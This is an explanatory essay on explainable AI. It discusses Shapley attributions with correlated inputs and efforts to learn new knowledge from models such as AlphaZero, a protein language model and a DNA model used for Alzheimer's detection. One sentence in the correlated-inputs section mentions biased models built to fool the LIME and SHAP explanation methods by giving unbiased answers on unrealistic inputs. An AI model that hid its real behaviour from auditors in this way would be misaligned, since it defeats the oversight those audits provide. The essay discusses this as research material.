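B: 1/2 × (0.5 − 0.5) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = **0**

With the correlation respected, they are

A: 1/2 × (1 − 0.5) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = **0.25**

B: 1/2 × (1 − 0.5) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = **0.25**

Suppose the bank retrains its model and gets one that outputs B and ignores A. The new model makes the same decision as the old one about every real applicant. The values calculated by breaking the correlation swap, so A gets 0 and B gets 0.5. The values calculated by preserving it remain 0.25 each, so they can't show which model the bank is using.

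The values that break the correlation therefore show which input the model uses, while those that preserve it measure a property of the data, roughly how much each fact reveals about the decision. In this town, an applicant's salary reveals just as much as her district. But even these values describe the model's decisions, not the borrowers' behaviour. They are evidence about who repays only if the model predicts repayment well, and they don't show that earning more causes anyone to repay. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states in its subtitle that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context".

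### The dispute over correlated inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue that breaking the correlation is the right choice. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. A person's district and salary may affect each other in ways nobody fully understands, but the entries cause the program's output, and anyone can change one entry without changing the other. They think it makes no sense to credit an input that the model never uses.

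In their original paper on SHAP, Lundberg and Lee proposed to respect the correlations between features, but this is hard to compute, so their program ignored them as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was correct and the theory was wrong. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP by bringing it closer to the theory.

Others, including Frye and colleagues, object that breaking the correlation means testing the model on impossible cases. No applicant in the town has A = 1 and B = 0. The model was not trained on any such applicant, so its answer may be arbitrary. The biased models that fooled LIME and SHAP were built to exploit this weakness by giving unbiased answers on unrealistic cases. Janzing and colleagues could correctly reply that the answer is still a fact about the model, but a bank that never meets such an applicant may not care.

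In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the goal. Researchers should break the correlation if they want to know about a particular model, but may do better to respect it if they want to use the model to learn about the world. The paper supports this with one experiment on loans and another on genes.

For the loans, they trained a model to predict defaults with data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, then set the top features to the population average one by one, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell far more with the ranking that broke the correlation. This was almost bound to happen. Their model was essentially a weighted sum, and for such a model the Shapley value with the correlation broken is

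attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

This is exactly how much the sum changes when the applicant's value becomes the average. The experiment illustrates the difference well, but it couldn't easily have produced the opposite result. It also measured only the model's prediction, so it doesn't show that an applicant who followed the advice would be more likely to repay.

For the genes, they used real measurements of gene activity from patients with a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug from 40 of the 1,000 genes, plus random noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, a weighted sum that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. If the model picks the wrong gene from a group, values that break the correlation give the right gene no credit. Values that respect the correlation share the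 credit among the group, and ranking the genes by these values recovered more of the 40.

Chen and colleagues also found a simpler way to get a similar result. They trained an Elastic Net, a related model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and explained it using a calculation that broke the correlation. This took seconds, whereas preparing the calculation that respected the correlation took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about genes may therefore do better to change the model than the method of explaining it.

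Values that respect the correlation can give credit to a feature that isn't among the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues showed this using health data on 25,535 people and a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it got some of the credit when they included it in the explanation, because it is correlated with some of the inputs. They suggest that this could help an auditor find out whether a model depends indirectly on a feature the developers left out, such as race, though they add that there are other ways to do this, including checking which inputs are correlated with the missing feature.

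Chen and colleagues recommend staying true to the model for most uses of XAI, since the goal is usually to explain the model itself. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial, and lists several papers on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues put them.

### Proposals to join the fields

In their introduction to a special issue of a data mining journal, Atzmueller and colleagues call for researchers to treat XAI and data mining together. They describe a black box as implicit knowledge and a readable model, such as a set of rules, as explicit knowledge. On this view, XAI usually starts with implicit knowledge and tries to make it explicit, while much of data mining aims for explicit knowledge from the start. They point out that the classic definition of knowledge discovery required patterns to be understandable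 long before XAI became popular.

The fields borrow methods from each other. LORD, a recent program that learns rules from data, finds the best rule for each training example. Its developers took this idea from XAI methods that explain one prediction at a time. In the other direction, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found patterns of activity inside neural networks that process graphs by adapting subgroup discovery, a data mining technique that looks for unusual groups of records.

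Some researchers would go further and avoid black boxes altogether. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that surrogate models often misrepresent the original, and that it is better to learn a readable model directly whenever possible. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful. Atzmueller and colleagues find this convincing where readable models are accurate enough, but they cite large comparisons in which black boxes predicted better on average. They still consider faithfulness the most important requirement for any explanation of a black box, so joining the fields wouldn't replace faithfulness with validity.

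Murdoch and colleagues combined both aims in 2019 when they defined interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships either contained in the data or learned by the model. They judged the result by how well the model predicts, how accurately the explanation describes the model, and how relevant the explanation is to a particular audience. The first two criteria correspond to the two terms in the inequality for the lender's rule, where either an inaccurate model or an inaccurate description could mislead the lender about borrowers.

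Their definition covers both sets of Shapley values for the applicant with A = B = 1, so it doesn't determine which set to report. A scientist who reads that salary contributed 0.25 may reasonably treat it as a clue to follow up in the data, but an applicant may respond by asking her employer for a raise, even though this bank's model ignores her salary.

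## Learning something new from a trained model

An engineer who finds that a loan model relies on postcodes has learned something about the model, but perhaps nothing about borrowers. But a model may have picked up a regularity that nobody had noticed. Explaining the model can then reveal something about the world, and the finding has to be new as well as true and understandable.

Many discoveries made with AI don't depend on explaining the AI. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a proof is correct, mathematicians can use the new theorem without knowing how the model found it.

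XAI is needed when a model's output doesn't show what the model has learned. For example, if a chess program wins with a strange move, a player can memorise the move, but this helps her only when the same position comes up again. To play better in other positions, she needs to understand the idea behind the move.

### Finding ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

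AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. For each position, the search produces a line of play that it rates best and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity along a good line and a worse one, then looked for a pattern that separated them. They represented a concept as a list of weights v, one per neuron, and chose the smallest weights (by the sum of their absolute sizes) that satisfied

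v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t

Here z⁺(t) is the activity after move t of the better line, z⁻(t) is the same for the worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Keeping the weights small sets most of them to zero, so each concept involves few neurons. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

In an invented example, a layer has three neurons, and the better line's activity exceeds the worse line's by (1, 0, 1) after the first move and (1, 1, −1) after the second. The weights (1, 0, 0) put the better line ahead by 1 both times. The weights (0, 0, 1) fail because they put it ahead by 1 and then behind by 1. The calculation also needs a minimum lead, because otherwise weights of zero would satisfy every inequality. If the minimum is 1, (1, 0, 0) is the smallest solution.

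To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program with slightly different strengths chose different moves. They also concentrated on the network's late layers, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in another strong chess model. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. Late layers therefore seem a sensible place to look for unfamiliar ideas, though failing to find human concepts there doesn't show that the layers contain better ones.

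Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already known, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For the first, they collected positions that fitted each concept and chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training improved the student's play more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

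The second filter measured novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns of activity in human games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error than human games for every number of patterns they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. A high score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't prove that no player has ever thought of it.

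### Teaching the ideas to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first solved one set of puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved a new set based on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

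| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The article prints the fourth player's second score as 7/15, but the gain of 6% it reports fits 7/16.)

All four players improved, but the first accounts for nearly half of the total gain. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept is one data point, any set of whole-number changes that fits these counts and this average gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, but the result is less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest.

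The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers compared student networks trained on a concept with networks trained on random positions, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players this experienced are less prone to it. The missing comparison also matters for XAI, because the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, and people have been learning from its games for years. The researchers' method contributed the choice of puzzles, and we can't tell from the experiment how much that choice helped.

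One concept the players were supposed to learn arises in an opening position where the grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the weakness. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

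Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what this puzzle had in common with another for the same concept, where AlphaZero prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. They suggested that the concept involves using tactical threats for long-term aims, but warned that their descriptions might not capture it fully. They didn't need to name the concept because they taught it by example, but this also means that nobody can be sure the grandmasters learned the network's concept rather than a related idea of their own that suggests some of the same moves.

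The researchers ran the experiment themselves and called it a proof of concept. They published the puzzles, so another team could try them on new players, with a control group. They did not release AlphaZero's code, its games, or the grandmasters' individual answers, so outsiders can't repeat the whole study.

### Missing labels in protein databases

Discoveries in biology are more obviously useful. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from these sequences as an ordinary language model learns from text. *InterPLM* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in one such model, ESM-2. Some features matched what biologists had recorded about proteins, and others formed coherent groups with no existing label.

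Protein databases are incomplete, so people can learn from a feature's apparent mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on 100 proteins, and the database records a certain binding site in 95 of them. A test of how well the feature matches the database would count the other five as errors, but some of them may have the binding site even though no one has recorded it. A biologist could examine those five first instead of searching the whole database.

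*InterPLM* presents filling in missing annotations as a practical use of its features. The team that developed the method also carried out the demonstration, and the paper describes the unfamiliar patterns it recovered only as "potentially new protein motifs". A match in a second database would support a proposed label if that database's label was derived independently. Testing a pattern that no database contains would require altering the protein in a laboratory to see whether its function changes.

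### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* makes a stronger claim. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models, studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of human DNA. Prima Mente, the company that built Pleiades, had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The training data for this task came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

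Goodfire expected the model to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that the model encoded both methylation and DNA fragment length. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder and gradients to estimate which features contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

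This was a finding about Pleiades. To turn it into a claim about the disease, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier that used measurements of the fragments themselves, although Goodfire chose some of these measurements based on what it had seen inside Pleiades. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful when it resampled the training data. It then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA.

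The table gives the chance that each classifier would score a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the classifier used | Result on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| all of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that it is better than methylation. Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. Goodfire suggests this may mean the classifier is specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also mean that it works poorly on samples from elsewhere.

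The test used new people, but it was not independent, because Goodfire did the analysis and Prima Mente was its client. A Goodfire customer story says Prima Mente needed to narrow down its model's possible signals before it could validate biomarkers and seek regulatory approval. Goodfire acknowledges the main weakness, which is that fragment length may reflect either the disease or something about how the samples were collected, and interpreting the model can't determine which.

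The idea wasn't entirely new either, because cancer researchers already study fragment lengths. Goodfire claims that nobody had applied them systematically to Alzheimer's. It describes interpretability's contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning the model helped researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first, and this seems fair. If a larger study confirms the signal, the finding will hold even if Goodfire was wrong about how Pleiades works.

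### From the model to the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out when a fact about a model supports a claim about the world. They begin with a traditional statistical model of school grades in Portugal, on a scale from 0 to 20:

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

Each number describes something about the students. The 0.77 means that students who score one point higher in Portuguese tend to score 0.77 points higher in maths. A neural network given all the available facts about the students predicted their grades better, cutting the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. But none of its weights can be interpreted on its own, as the 0.77 can, because the effect of each depends on all the others.

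Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat the network as a description of the students only as a whole. They propose five steps for learning from it:

1. State a precise question about the world, such as what maths grade to expect from students with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that the best possible model could answer it, if necessary with some further knowledge of the data.
3. Find a calculation that extracts the answer from the best model, and gives nearly the same answer for a model that is nearly as good.
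4. Apply the calculation to the actual model, using realistic data.
5. Estimate the uncertainty that comes from the limited data and from the model's own errors.

For the grades, the best possible model would predict the average maths grade of students who share all the recorded facts. The calculation is then

expected maths grade at Portuguese grade p = average prediction for students whose Portuguese grade is p

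If three students have 12 in Portuguese and the model predicts maths grades of 9, 11 and 13, the answer is 11, the average of these predictions. Changing every student's Portuguese grade to 12 and then averaging the predictions would be a mistake, because it would create unrealistic cases like those in the dispute over correlated inputs.

The answer describes an association and doesn't show that extra lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Freiesleben and colleagues say that researchers generally can't use models of this kind to answer such causal questions without further assumptions or experimental data.

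Step 2 shows how the Alzheimer's claim could be wrong. Suppose the clinic stored patients' blood for longer than other people's, and that DNA breaks up in storage. (Nothing suggests this happened.) The best possible model of the clinic's data would then use fragment length, and a faithful explanation would report it. A larger sample from the same clinic wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a sample from a clinic that stored all blood for the same length of time would.

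These conditions fit AlphaZero less well, because they are meant for models that learn from labelled examples, and AlphaZero learned by playing. But the rules of chess are completely known, so if AlphaZero's plan seems wrong, someone can play it out or use another program to look for a refutation.

Freiesleben and colleagues also call the analysis of single parts of a model a "hopeless enterprise", because networks spread information across many parts. The chess, protein and Alzheimer's studies all looked inside a model, but mostly for patterns across neurons, which avoids part of the objection. A pattern that correlates with a concept may still not function as that concept in the model. This matters less for discovery than for repairing a model, because a mislabelled feature can still suggest a good hypothesis, as long as somebody tests the hypothesis in the real world.

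### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model may depend on which accurate model the researchers happened to train. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

If an accurate model depends on a feature, that feature probably carries some information about the outcome in that data, but a feature the model does not use may be just as informative. Suppose that one model diagnoses 80 of 100 people correctly from fragment length, and another diagnoses 80 correctly from methylation. Someone who explains only the first model may wrongly conclude that methylation carries no information about the disease.

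Training several models helps to show which results depend on the choice of model. Suppose that three equally accurate networks predict average maths grades of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 for students with a grade of 12 in Portuguese, but 4, 7 and 10 for students with a grade of 5. The choice of network hardly affects the first result but greatly affects the second. Freiesleben and colleagues include this kind of variation in their confidence intervals. In their example, the results were fairly certain for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 and very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) stresses that researchers often neglect uncertainty when they interpret models.

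Their combined interval also assumes that the training method would get the right answer on average, which nobody can test. Networks trained on the same badly stored blood samples may all agree on fragment length and still be wrong about the disease. The chess study examined one system and the Alzheimer's study one model, so neither shows whether a second, equally good model would have suggested the same idea.

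### Learning from the learners

Some researchers want to make this kind of discovery a regular part of science. In *Explainable AI* (January 2026), Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo ask whether people can "learn from the learners" when a model outperforms human theories. They want to combine XAI with methods for finding causes to discover scientific laws, improve designs, and certify that AI systems are safe.

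Symbolic regression, a favoured method for discovery, searches for a short equation that fits a set of numbers. The program PySR starts with simple pieces such as addition and multiplication, combines them into many candidate equations, and selects for those that are both short and accurate. Another approach, SINDy, starts with a list of possible terms and keeps as few as it needs to fit the data.

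Here is an invented example of the second approach. A population x, in thousands, changes at the following rates:

| x | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rate of change | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The program may use a constant, x, x² and x³. It finds that two terms are enough:

rate = 2x − x²

A biologist can interpret this equation as growth that slows because of crowding and stops at a population of 2,000. The equation predicts a rate of −8 at a population of 4,000, which she can check with a new measurement. A neural network might fit the four numbers just as well, but it would not give her an equation to interpret.

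Symbolic regression is ordinary knowledge discovery when it fits an equation to measurements. When it fits one to the outputs of a neural network, the equation is a surrogate model that explains the network and may repeat its mistakes. Testing the equation on new measurements matters more in that case, because it has not yet been checked against the population itself.

Vinuesa and colleagues would accept a simple law that fits existing data slightly worse, if it holds more widely. They cite Galileo's constant gravity, which ignores air resistance. (They also say that Kepler's elliptical orbits were less accurate than Ptolemy's system, which is wrong. Kepler's tables predicted the planets' positions much better.)

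Their most interesting example of improving a design concerns turbulence. Researchers used SHAP to find the structures in a turbulent flow that mattered most to a network's predictions. They then trained a second AI system to control the flow. Rewarding it for weakening these structures reduced drag more effectively than rewarding it directly for reducing drag. A successful intervention based on an explanation is stronger evidence for it than an expert finding it plausible. The evidence would be stronger still if weakening equally large structures that SHAP ranked low had not reduced drag.

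Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explainability "can be illusory". A map of important inputs isn't necessarily a true explanation, and an account that resembles human reasoning can give people a false sense of understanding. They want researchers to test whether explanations are stable and reflect causal influence.

The chess study avoids part of this danger because the researchers taught with examples and scored the players' moves instead of asking whether they felt they understood. But the study had no control group, so it can't show that the players learned the particular concepts. A different danger in the Alzheimer's study is that fragment length could be a stable and completely faithful explanation of Pleiades, yet only reflect how a clinic handled blood. Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model, so they can't detect this.

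Neither study has found a causal mechanism, which Vinuesa and colleagues hope XAI will deliver. Goodfire says larger trials of its biomarker are under way. A convincing trial would fix the 11 measures in advance, recruit patients from several clinics that handle blood in the same way, and leave the analysis to people with no stake in the result. Even if the trial succeeded, it would show only that fragment length helps to detect the disease, and biologists would still have to study what breaks the DNA to find out why.
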